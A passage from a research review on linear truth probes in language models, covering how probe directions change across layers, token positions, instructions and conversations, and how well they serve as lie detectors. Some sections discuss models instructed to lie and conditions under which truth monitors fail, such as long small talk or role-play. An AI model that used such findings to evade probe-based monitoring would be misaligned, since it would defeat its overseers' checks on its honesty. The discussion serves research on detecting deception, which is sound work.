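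In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. Truth in the arithmetic tasks and in F4 and F5 became decodable much later. At layer 12, the probe for A1 still had an AUROC of only about 0.65. Poulis and colleagues' explanation is that the model can retrieve a city's location directly but has to compute a sum before it can compare the result with the one in the statement.

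F3 looks like a counting task but behaved like F2, probably because the model only has to check whether both cities are in the country. To test this, the researchers lengthened the list one city at a time. The AUROC fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and hardly fell further with four or five. So the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

The share of activation variance along the probe's direction also differs greatly between tasks. At layer 25, it was 17% in F0 but only 1% in A1, although true and false sums were still clearly separable in A1. For the hardest tasks, the separation was poor even at this depth. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve these tasks, so the probe may be weak on A3 or F5 simply because the model hasn't computed the answer.

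The directions are also partly specific to the task. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. The layer therefore contained linearly readable information about the truth of F4 statements, but mostly along a different direction from the one that worked for F3.

### Why early probes reverse on negated statements

To test whether the early-layer probes had found truth, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at each layer on affirmative statements (F0) and tested it on negated ones (F1). At layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on F1 was close to 0, meaning that the probes ranked almost every false negated statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on F0 worked well on F1.

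The four possible combinations suggest what the early probes detect:

| Statement | City and country match | Contains "not" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | Yes | No |

F0 contains only statements like the first two, which are true exactly when the city and country match, so a probe that detects the match gets a perfect score. F1 contains only statements like the last two, which are false when the city and country match, so the same probe ranks false statements above true ones. To represent truth for both kinds of statement, the model has to combine the match with the presence or absence of "not", and it has apparently done so by the middle layers.

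Marks and Tegmark had seen the same development in Llama-2-13B. They plotted the activations for affirmative and negated city statements at several layers, along the two axes with the most variance. In early layers, the direction from false to true in the negated statements was opposite to that in the affirmative ones. Further up, the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model first represents something like "close association", as between Beijing and China, and later a more abstract concept that fits both sets of statements.

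Their evidence consists of plots rather than probe scores, and the plots show only the strongest variation, so a truth direction could exist well before the layer where it becomes visible. The near-zero scores in Llama-3.1-8B are firmer evidence that a probe trained on affirmative statements would mislead a user at early layers.

Poulis and colleagues say the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Polarity alone can't explain the result, because all the statements in F0 are affirmative and a polarity probe would give them all the same output. Detecting whether the city and country match explains both the near-perfect score on F0 and the near-zero score on F1.

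### One truth direction or two

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) had already explained the failure on negated statements with two directions at a single layer. Along the general truth direction, t_G, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, true statements score higher than false ones when affirmative and lower when negated. For statements about cities, t_P therefore corresponds to whether the city is in the country named.

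Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A simple version of the account is then:

h = average + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P + other variation

True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and true and false negated ones by 2(t_G − t_P). A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements has weights proportional to t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones exceeds that of the false ones by an amount proportional to:

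(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

How well the probe ranks negated statements depends only on the lengths of t_P and t_G. It ranks them in reverse if t_P is longer, performs at chance if the two vectors are equally long, and ranks them correctly if t_G is longer.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column of the table follows from the formula above:

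| Layer | Share of t_P | Share of t_G | Expected result of an affirmative probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | Reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Near chance |
| 16 | Smaller than t_G | Larger than t_P | Correct order |

These shares also roughly reproduce the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw. Suppose that the shares are proportional to the squared lengths and that t_G and t_P are perpendicular. The cosine between the affirmative and the negated truth direction at layer 7 is then:

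(0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58

This corresponds to an angle of about 126°. The angle is 90° at layer 12 and shrinks after that. The AUROC can be close to 0 even if the two directions aren't exactly opposite. If true and false statements are five standard deviations apart and the noise is equal in all directions, an angle of 126° gives an AUROC of about 0.02.

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 of their 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transitional stage, in which the model has begun to represent truth in general but the earlier feature is still equally strong. On this view, Bürger and colleagues would have found mostly t_P at layer 7 and mostly t_G at a later layer.

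The way researchers usually choose a layer may favour such a stage. Bürger and colleagues took the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance:

ratio = (squared distances of the two class averages from the overall average) / (variance within the true class + variance within the false class)

This ratio is high where true and false statements are far apart compared with the spread within each group. It doesn't measure whether different kinds of statement are separated along the same direction. When Poulis and colleagues computed the ratio for their nine tasks, it also peaked at different layers for different tasks.

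The transitional account fits the probe scores well, but the variance shares come from one model. A falling share for t_P also doesn't show that the model removes the information about matches, because the share would fall if t_P stayed the same length while t_G grew. What an early layer writes into the residual stream remains there by default, so the polarity-dependent direction could still be readable near the top of the network.

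Bürger and colleagues used "universal" to mean across models, not across layers. *Truth is Universal* reports the two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and two versions of Llama 3 8B. If the same rule for selecting a layer picks a similar stage of processing in each model, the structure could appear in all of these models but in only some layers of each.

The lie detector that Bürger and colleagues built on their account is useful in either case. They trained it on both affirmative and negated statements so that it could separate the two directions. It classified 94% of simple statements correctly. In 52 more realistic scenarios, some of which involved lies written by the model itself, it reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. They acknowledge that the general direction may be a combination of other features, which could stop occurring together in new kinds of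 text.

### Comparing layers without a transfer test

Poulis and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between probes from every pair of layers. For F0 to F3, the cosines changed sharply in the middle of the network. Probes from early layers pointed in different directions from later ones, and probes from late layers were more similar to each other. The researchers interpret this as convergence on a more stable truth direction. F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks showed weaker convergence. In those tasks, low cosines with early layers are largely uninformative, because a probe that can't yet separate true from false has no meaningful direction.

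Poulis and colleagues didn't test a truth probe from one layer on the activations of another, and neither did Marks and Tegmark, who ran their probing experiments at one chosen layer per model. The cosines between probe weights are only a partial substitute for such a test, because the angle between two probes doesn't determine how well one of them transfers to the other's layer.

The two-direction account shows what such a matrix could reveal. Suppose that t_G has the same direction at layer 7 and at a late layer, and that t_P has become negligible by the late layer. For affirmative statements, the cosine between the two layers' truth directions is then:

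√(0.10 / (0.10 + 0.38)) = 0.46

With a separation of five standard deviations and equal noise, the transfer AUROC is about 0.95 in both directions. A matrix computed only from affirmative statements would look almost like the filled square that a stable code produces, even though the main signal had changed from the match to truth.

Adding negated statements would make the test more informative. In the same example, the late-layer probe would also score about 0.95 on negated statements at layer 7, whereas the probe trained on affirmative statements at layer 7 ranks false negated statements above true ones. This would show that the general truth direction is already present at layer 7 but weaker than the match. If the late-layer probe instead scored at chance at layer 7, the model would have created the direction later or changed it between the two layers.

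*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports both the cosines and the transfer matrix for preferences. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and calculated from its choices how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained probes at 20 layers to predict these preference strengths from the activation at the token that ends the user's message. The correlation between predictions and preferences was already about 0.6 at layer 2, peaked at about 0.83 around layers 29 to 32, and then declined slowly.

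The probes formed two groups, one from layers 2 to 17 and one from layers 29 to 59. Directions from the early group were nearly perpendicular to those from the late group. Within the late group, the cosines between directions were at least 0.5, and above 0.8 for neighbouring layers. Probes transferred well throughout the late group, even where the cosine was only about 0.5, which is a reason not to infer too much from the cosines between truth probes.

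The researchers also ran the prompt with its two tasks in the opposite order, took the activation at the end of the user's message, and inserted it into the original prompt. This reversed the model's choice in more than half of cases at each layer from 28 to 34, but almost never from layer 35 on. Preferences remained decodable through layer 59, the last layer tested. Much of the stable late block may therefore reflect information that remains in the residual stream after the model has used it to choose.

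A truth matrix might have a similar late block for the same reason, but the preference results can't establish that. The preference probe was trained on choices between tasks. It also separates true from false statements in Gemma, with averages 1.9 standard deviations apart, but the researchers didn't repeat the comparison across layers for these statements.

### A Greek experiment with word order

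*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) applies King and Dehaene's transfer matrix to grammar. In Greek, the verb of a relative clause can come before or after its subject without changing the meaning, because case endings mark who does what. The researchers generated 128 sentences, each with either the usual subject-first order or the less usual verb-first order, and ran them through a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B.

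They trained a classifier at each layer to identify the order and tested it at all the others. Classifiers from about layers 5 to 19 worked across most of that range. Classifiers could barely decode the order in the last layers. They then trained one classifier on layers 20 to 31 together and tested it on each earlier layer. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 at a series of early layers, and they concluded that late layers recode the sentences towards the usual order.

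For each sentence and layer, the researchers reduced all the activations after the start of the relative clause to four numbers: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). The classifier used these numbers instead of the activations themselves. Two layers can have very different directions for word order and still have similar summary statistics, and the reverse is also possible. Transfer between layers in this study is therefore weak evidence about directions in the residual stream.

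The main figure cited for the recoding is that the late classifier labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as having the usual order. But it also gave that label to 98.0% of the sentences that did have the usual order, so its accuracy was 49.3%. A shifted cutoff would also make the classifier give almost every sentence the same label, and a shift is likely here because the variance of activations typically grows with depth.

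Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that losing information would not by itself produce such one-sided errors. A shifted cutoff could produce them whether or not the information is still there. The two percentages differ by only 1.3 points, which is less than one sentence per layer if each order has 64 sentences.

A shifted cutoff can't push the AUROC below 0.5, so some reversal remains, but the percentages suggest that it is modest. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, 98.0% and 99.3% correspond to averages 0.40 standard deviations apart, in the wrong order. The AUROC would then be:

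Φ(−0.40 / √2) = 0.39

This estimate is rough because it relies on the few sentences in the tails, but it is much closer to chance than the near-zero scores for negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers also found that most of the classifier's four weights changed sign around layer 22, which supports a reversal. They saw the same general pattern with 1,024 sentences and in two related models. However, decoding was already weakening at these depths, which makes the weights less reliable. The late classifier's training data also mixed layers from before and after the sign change. Repeating the test on the full activations, training on one layer at a time, would show whether the direction itself reverses.

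### Using the change between layers as the signal

The studies so far treat changes between layers as something to explain. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, use them as the input to a classifier. They subtract the activation at each layer from the one at the next:

change(i, l) = h(i, l + 1) − h(i, l)

Each vector is what one layer adds at position i. An LSTM reads these vectors through all layers at the first token, then all layers at the second, and so on. It predicts whether a prepared answer to a multiple-choice question is correct.

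Simple measures, such as the size of each change or how sharply its direction turns, carried some information but didn't work consistently across datasets. The LSTM did better. Damirchi and colleagues trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on eight others, using Llama-3.1-8B. For all eight training sets they tried, its average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of a linear probe on the middle layer.

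To find the source of this advantage, they removed parts of the input for some of the training sets. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on the datasets not used for training:

| Classifier and input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer, last token | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM, one middle layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
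| LSTM, all layers, last token | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| Network that ignores order, all changes | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| LSTM, all changes | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| LSTM, all activations instead of changes | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

An LSTM restricted to one layer was no better than the linear probe, so a more powerful classifier alone doesn't explain the gain. Reading several layers helps, and the order of the changes from layer to layer also matters. For ARC-Easy, the last token alone gives nearly all of the benefit.

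The case for using changes instead of activations is weaker. Damirchi and colleagues argue that subtraction removes persistent information about the words and leaves the process of reasoning. But the LSTM did better with activations when trained on two of the three datasets, by 4.3 points for ARC-Challenge and 0.2 for ARC-Easy. Changes were clearly better only for OpenBookQA, where each prompt includes a relevant fact before the question. The LSTM may have relied too much on the wording of these facts when it was given activations.

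The changes also contain almost the same information as the activations, because they add up to the residual stream without the initial token vector, but the information is arranged differently. If one layer writes a truth signal along w and no later layer alters it, w · h stays high at all the layers above, but w · change is high only at the layer that wrote it. Changes could therefore help identify the layer where a signal appears, which a stable block in a transfer matrix can't do. The LSTM doesn't identify this layer, because its learned features are hard to interpret.

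Choosing a better layer for the linear probe closes little of its gap with the LSTM. Damirchi and colleagues tried every layer from the middle to the top. For the probe trained on ARC-Challenge, choosing the best layer in hindsight raised the average over all nine datasets from 71.0% to 71.9%, compared with 79.6% for the LSTM.

The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge beat the linear probe by an average of 8.8 points on the other datasets, but one result inflates that average. This LSTM reached 96.9% on the yes–no questions of BoolQ, while an LSTM trained on BoolQ itself reached only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the average advantage falls to 4.2 points.

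### How instructions change the truth direction

The truth direction at a given layer also depends on the model's instructions. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same factual statements with an instruction either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they calculated the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at every layer, using only cases in which the model followed the instruction.

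The two directions were almost parallel in early layers. They began to diverge at about layer 9 and were nearly opposite in the later layers. The pattern was similar across many wordings of the instruction to lie, and when the model was told to agree with a user's false opinion. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction.

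Their cosines compare the two instructions at the same layer, so they don't show how far either direction turns between layers. The late direction may also represent something other than truth. A model that lies says "False" about a true statement and "True" about a false one. If the late layers represent the word the model is about to say, the directions under the two instructions will be opposite even if a separate representation of truth hasn't changed.

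One observation doesn't fully fit this explanation. When the model was told to lie but answered truthfully, its activations along the true–false direction resembled neither those for honest answers nor those for successful lies. If the direction represented only the upcoming word, they should have resembled those for honest answers.

Yang and colleagues also took the average outputs of a few middle-layer attention heads in the lying condition and copied them into honest runs. This shifted both the answer and the angle between the directions, while copying outputs from the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They say this points to a common cause but doesn't prove that the rotation produces the lie.

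Even a neutral question in the prompt can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with a prompt that first asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". For F0 to F2, the probes trained on the two versions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers.

Their control experiments suggest the question is only part of the reason. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", so the text ended with the statement, the probes were again closely aligned with those for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a meaningless phrase, the cosines stayed low at most layers, though higher than with the real question. Changing the colon after "Answer" to a full stop made little difference.

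The question itself did affect transfer between tasks. At layer 25, probes trained on two-step arithmetic (A2) transferred only weakly to F0, F1 and F2 with bare statements. With an instruction to judge correctness, their average AUROC on these tasks was 0.96, while the control prompts did not improve transfer in this way. But much of the change in direction seems to come from the change in token position, since the activation was read after "Answer:" instead of at the end of the statement.

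## Whether a probe trained at one token position works at others

The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia." can't be judged true or false until "Latvia", and the full stop adds no facts. Most researchers nevertheless train their truth probes on the last token. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that this assumes the model carries the information unchanged from the deciding word to the end of the text. Patching results suggest that models do store a statement's truth at punctuation, but the text after a claim may be much longer than a full stop. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad prefer to read the information where it first appears. In ordinary text, however, the deciding word isn't marked, so a practical probe has to give sensible scores at every token.

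### Last-token probes on other tokens

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a last-token probe on city statements, using layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, and applied it to every token of several example texts. They combined it with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to decide when a score is too unusual for either label and the probe should abstain. In five of the examples, the probe gave confident labels to tokens that came before any claim, although it should have abstained on words like "the", "city" and "of".

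In one example, a false statement was part of a longer text that ended with a question mark. The probe's score was 0.39 at the full stop, which correctly counts as false, but 0.95 at the question mark, which counts as true. It also gave high scores to some words in a sentence that made no factual claim.

The errors in the case study are good evidence that a probe's cutoff doesn't transfer to other token positions, but they don't show that the truth direction differs between tokens. The average activation at "city" differs from the average at the full stop, however the sentence continues. This difference can push all of a fixed probe's scores to one side of its cutoff without changing their ranking.

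In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), researchers studied a model that solves puzzles step by step. They trained probes for the state of the puzzle at the token that ends the clues, then applied them unchanged at every later position of the solution. The probes' squared error rose sharply as the puzzle filled up, to about 1.0 in layer 8. But their AUROC stayed at about 1.0 in layers 4 to 7 and never fell below about 0.98 in layer 8, so the probes' directions still worked and only their fixed offsets had become wrong.

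### A probe for true, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose sAwMIL, a probe that uses all the tokens of a statement and labels it "true", "false" or "neither". They built three datasets, about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements contain invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

Training uses multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of items and not to each one. For the part of the probe that detects true statements, the procedure is:

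1. Treat each statement as a group of token activations. A true statement must contain at least one token with the signal, and other statements contain none.
2. Fit a linear classifier under these constraints and score every token of the true statements.
3. Label a token positive if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the deciding part of the statement, such as "Latvia". Label all other tokens negative.
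4. Fit an ordinary linear classifier to these token labels.

Two more classifiers detect "false" and "neither" in the same way, and a final step turns the three scores into probabilities. In the example texts, the classifiers gave labels only at the deciding words. But during training, step 3 marks the deciding words and labels all earlier tokens negative. The lack of labels on "The city of" therefore results from the training and isn't a finding about the model.

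Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their metric is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every label is right and 0 for guessing. The table gives averages for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other two. The comparison probe is a linear classifier with the same three labels, trained only on last tokens:

| Training data | Last-token probe, read at the last token | Last-token probe, read at all tokens | sAwMIL, all statements | sAwMIL, without abstentions |
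|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Medicines | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Word meanings | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The last column excludes the statements on which sAwMIL abstained, and this accounts for most of its lead over the last-token probe. When both have to label every statement, sAwMIL is only 0.02 to 0.04 better than a last-token probe read at the last token. Its main advantage is that it can be used without choosing a token position in advance.

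The fall in the second column is partly due to how the probe combines the tokens. It gives the statement the label with the highest score at any token, so one misleading token can cause an error. If each of ten earlier tokens had an independent 5% chance of outscoring the deciding word, about 40% of statements would get their label from one of those earlier tokens.

The effect of reading a last-token probe at all tokens varies greatly between models. When researchers trained and tested probes on city statements, the probe for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. The probe for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.98 to 0.00, and this result did not vary when the researchers resampled the test statements. This suggests that every statement got the same label, which would happen if a token common to all of them always had the highest score.

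Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a similar comparison for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The score at the last token separated the labels better than the highest score over all tokens, for both concepts in every model. The directions were fitted at the last token, which is therefore a good place to read them, so this result doesn't contradict the case for sAwMIL.

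Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that sAwMIL's directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and conclude that models don't encode truth along a single axis. However, the "true" classifier has to separate true statements from both false and "neither" statements. If the three class averages were equally far apart, this alone would give the two directions a cosine of −0.5. The result is evidence that "neither" has its own direction, but not that separating true from false requires more than one direction.

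### Labels for individual tokens

A researcher can also label the wrong words directly. *Try training token-level probes*, a forum post about a short research project, describes an attempt with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Its author used Claude to write about 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. A second Claude model then marked the tokens that made an answer wrong, such as "London" in "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." After the author removed faulty annotations, only about 100 questions had usable labels.

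A logistic regression probe on layer 12 gave high scores to the words that made an answer wrong and low scores to nearly everything else. Probes trained on the last token, or on the average over all tokens, gave much more diffuse scores. A probe trained to predict the answer's label from every token, including those before the error, did badly. The first probe even classified whole answers better than the averaging probe, although the two had different test sets.

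The probe missed some errors, including ones involving Warsaw and Sofia, and had trouble with names that span several tokens, which were also annotated inconsistently. It sometimes gave high scores to numbers and other harmless words. It worked only partly on statements that weren't in question-and-answer form. The author chose the strength of the penalty on large weights using the test set and describes the displayed examples as lightly cherry-picked.

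Another difficulty is that the word that makes a statement false may come before the text needed to judge it. In "The human heart has two chambers", the error is "two", but the model has not yet processed "chambers" at that point.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used token labels on a much larger scale. They had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and a Claude model with web search checked each of these entities. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels in 84% of 50 cases. In a separate test with inserted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

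Obeso and colleagues trained one linear probe per model, near the top of the network, and applied it to every token. They scored each entity by its highest-scoring token, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did not work as well on long ones.

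One probe can therefore find wrong entities at many different places in a text. But it was trained on all these places together, and this is much easier than transfer from one position to another. Suppose that k positions have truth directions at right angles to each other, with equal noise and a separation of d standard deviations at each. A probe that adds up the k directions has an AUROC at each position of:

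AUROC = Φ( d / √(2k) )

For d = 3, a separate probe at each position would score 0.98 there, but 0.50 at any other position. The combined probe would still score 0.93 with two positions and 0.75 with ten. A good score for a probe trained on many positions is therefore only weak evidence that the positions share a direction. Giulianelli and colleagues found that one classifier trained on all words had hidden the difference between two codes in their LSTM.

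### Conversations that continue after a lie

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested whether truth probes still work at the end of a conversation when many tokens about something else follow a false statement. They use "lie" for any false statement, since they wrote the conversations rather than having the models generate them.

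They started from 5,202 true and false statements, some of them negated, on six topics and put each statement into three short conversation formats that end with the assistant's true or false statement. They then lengthened each format by adding small talk after the statement. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and the probe always read the last token, in layers 12 to 20. For each test, they held out one topic, trained the probe on the other topics in one format, and applied it to the held-out topic in another format.

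Probes trained on bare statements worked quite well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversation format instead did not help, and the probe from Bürger and colleagues, which separates truth from negation, did not help either.

A shifted cutoff can't explain why the probe does poorly when small talk follows a lie, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations for each format and topic. Attention is causal, so the small talk can't change the activations at the lie itself, and a probe reading there would give the same score as before. The probe does poorly only because it reads a later token, where information about the earlier statement's truth is either absent or encoded along a different direction.

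Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that, after small talk, the last token attends too little to the lie. So they ended every conversation, in training and testing, with a fixed key phrase prompting the model to consider whether the conversation contains a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations for all three formats and in both models. Transfer between the short formats became slightly worse in some cases, but average transfer across all formats improved significantly.

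A control experiment tested whether the content of the phrase mattered by replacing the question about lies with a request to count the letters in the conversation. The control phrase worked better than no phrase but less well than the question about lies. Part of the improvement therefore comes from ending all conversations with the same words. The remaining improvement suggests that a question about truth makes the model move the relevant information to the end of the text, although the experiment doesn't measure attention.

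Plots of the activations fit this explanation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens projected the activations from long conversations onto the two axes along which those from short conversations varied most. The points for long conversations covered a much smaller area with a different shape when the key phrase was absent, but looked similar to the points for short conversations when it was present.

The remedy would need more work before anyone could use it to monitor a model. Centring requires many conversations in the same format, whereas a monitor may have only one. The tests also covered only simple lies and two models with 8 billion parameters.

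### Conversations that change what counts as true

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a probe can also become wrong about some questions while staying right about others. They asked their main model, Gemma 3 27B, yes–no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and read the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. The probe therefore always reads a token with the same role, however much text comes before it.

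The training questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A first probe was trained on questions with no earlier text. When questions followed a statement that today is "opposite day" and a few examples of reversed answers, this probe ranked false answers above true ones. It may have learned which answer the model was expected to give instead of which one was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new logistic regression on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, using labels that always matched the facts.

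They then replayed prewritten conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points in each conversation, they inserted the test questions and calculated:

margin = sum over questions of (score with the factual answer − score with the false answer)

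For generic questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative, so the probe now rated the false answers as more factual. The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the share it answered correctly:

| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite-day prompt | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
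|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Several further experiments narrow down the cause:

- **The model's own replies:** Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, and the margins changed in a similar way. The effect doesn't depend on text from another model.
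- **An argument:** In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin went back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.
- **Stories:** After a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious model with the same name as the tested one had a somewhat larger effect, but still much less than the conversations.
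- **A correction:** At the end of the chakra conversation, they added a turn in which the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the facts without becoming positive.

The change was strongest in the 27B model, somewhat weaker in the 12B, and almost absent in the 4B. Size itself may explain this, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any earlier text, so there was no reliable baseline for the longer tests.

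### Did the code move or the content?

The margins may be negative because the model represents truth along a different direction by the end of the conversation, so the old probe no longer detects it. Alternatively, the direction may have stayed the same while the model came to represent different answers as true within the conversation.

The results on the generic questions favour the second reading. If the direction had changed for everything the model reads late in a conversation, the probe would also have failed on questions about sound and vacuums. The results from the argument script favour it too, because the sign changed with the side the model was playing, not with the amount of text before the question. The model's own answers are further evidence, since they became wrong on the topics where the probe did.

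Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe did on held-out generic questions after the conversations, which weakens this evidence because it favours layers where these questions keep their sign. This is less of a concern because the generic questions scored better than the topic questions at every layer from about layer 24, where factuality becomes reliably decodable.

The correction experiment fits the second reading less well. After the added turn, the probe's margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so part of the model's encoding may have shifted. Lampinen and colleagues suggest instead that criticizing itself made the model less confident.

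Even if the direction stayed the same, it may not represent truth. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model adopts a role and its representations change to fit that role, which they distinguish from a change in belief. The opposite-day training rules out a probe that only follows the expected answer in that one setting, but not one that tracks what is true according to the current role. Another direction might still follow the facts. Researchers could look for it by training a probe on topic questions from conversations in which the model plays opposing roles, then testing it on a topic left out of training. The questions would need clear answers, which is a problem for questions about a model's consciousness.

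These results and the small-talk experiment suggest that a token's role affects transfer more than its distance from the training position. Lampinen and colleagues' probe worked on generic questions after a whole conversation, where it still read a "Yes" or "No" right after a question. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens' probes failed after a little small talk, where the last token was unrelated to the statement. But the two studies used different models, and neither varied role and distance separately.

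### Pieces of a transfer matrix

No published study seems to have trained truth probes at every token position and tested each one at all the others. Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe at each position and found that the probes predicted correctness best at the exact answer tokens. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained correctness probes at the last two tokens of an answer. Probes at both positions failed to generalize across tasks, but this doesn't show whether the two positions share a correctness direction.

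Poulis and colleagues trained probes at the end of a statement and after "Answer:", and the probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in early and middle layers. This suggests that the two positions encode truth differently, but comparing directions doesn't test whether a probe trained at one position works at the other. The puzzle study did run such a test in each layer, applying a probe trained at one position to all the others. The probes transferred almost perfectly, but they predicted the state of a puzzle instead of truth.

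*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found much weaker transfer across a stretch of reasoning. It probed how two models with 32 billion parameters represent a source's methodology. The AUROC of the same difference-in-means probe fell from 0.83 before the reasoning to 0.64 after it in a Qwen model, and from 0.92 to 0.71 in OLMo 3.1. The signal may have become weaker or changed direction.

*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models judge who wrote a text, gives evidence that a model can encode information differently at different token positions. The researchers transferred probes between a base model and its post-trained version and measured how well they separated the classes. At the tokens of the text, the separation fell by at most 0.15 standard deviations on average at any depth. At the position where the model forms its answer, the probes transferred only partially, and hardly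 at all in one case. Post-training therefore changed the encoding at the answer position but not at the text, so the two positions can't have shared one direction both before and after post-training.

A full matrix for truth would require matching positions carefully. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the third token from the end is a different kind of token in Llama's chat format than in Gemma's, because the markers that introduce the assistant's reply differ in length. The mix of labels should also be the same at every position. In their speech network, Liu and colleagues trained decoders at each of four positions within a word and tested them at all four. They used only vowels so that the sounds were about equally common at each position.

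### What copying, recomputation and separate codes predict

In "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", truth may be decodable both at "Canada" and at the colon. One possibility is that the model determines the answer at "Canada" and an attention head copies it to the colon. Let Δ be the difference between the average true and the average false activation at "Canada", a the head's attention weight, and M the linear transformation it applies. Leaving aside normalization, the difference that the head writes at the colon is:

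Δ_colon = a × M Δ

If the model copies truth information from "Canada" to the colon, truth should become decodable at the colon in a higher layer than at "Canada". A probe trained at "Canada" may still fail at the colon, because M can change the direction of Δ. But a researcher can calculate M Δ from the model's weights and the activations at "Canada". If copying is the explanation, M Δ should separate true from false statements at the colon without any training there.

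With recomputation, attention brings information about Chicago and Canada to the colon, and the layers work out the answer again there. Truth could then become decodable at the colon in the same layer as at "Canada", or even in a lower one. A probe trained at either token may also work well at the other, because the feed-forward part of a layer has the same weights at every position. If the same units do the computation at both tokens, they write the result in the same direction.

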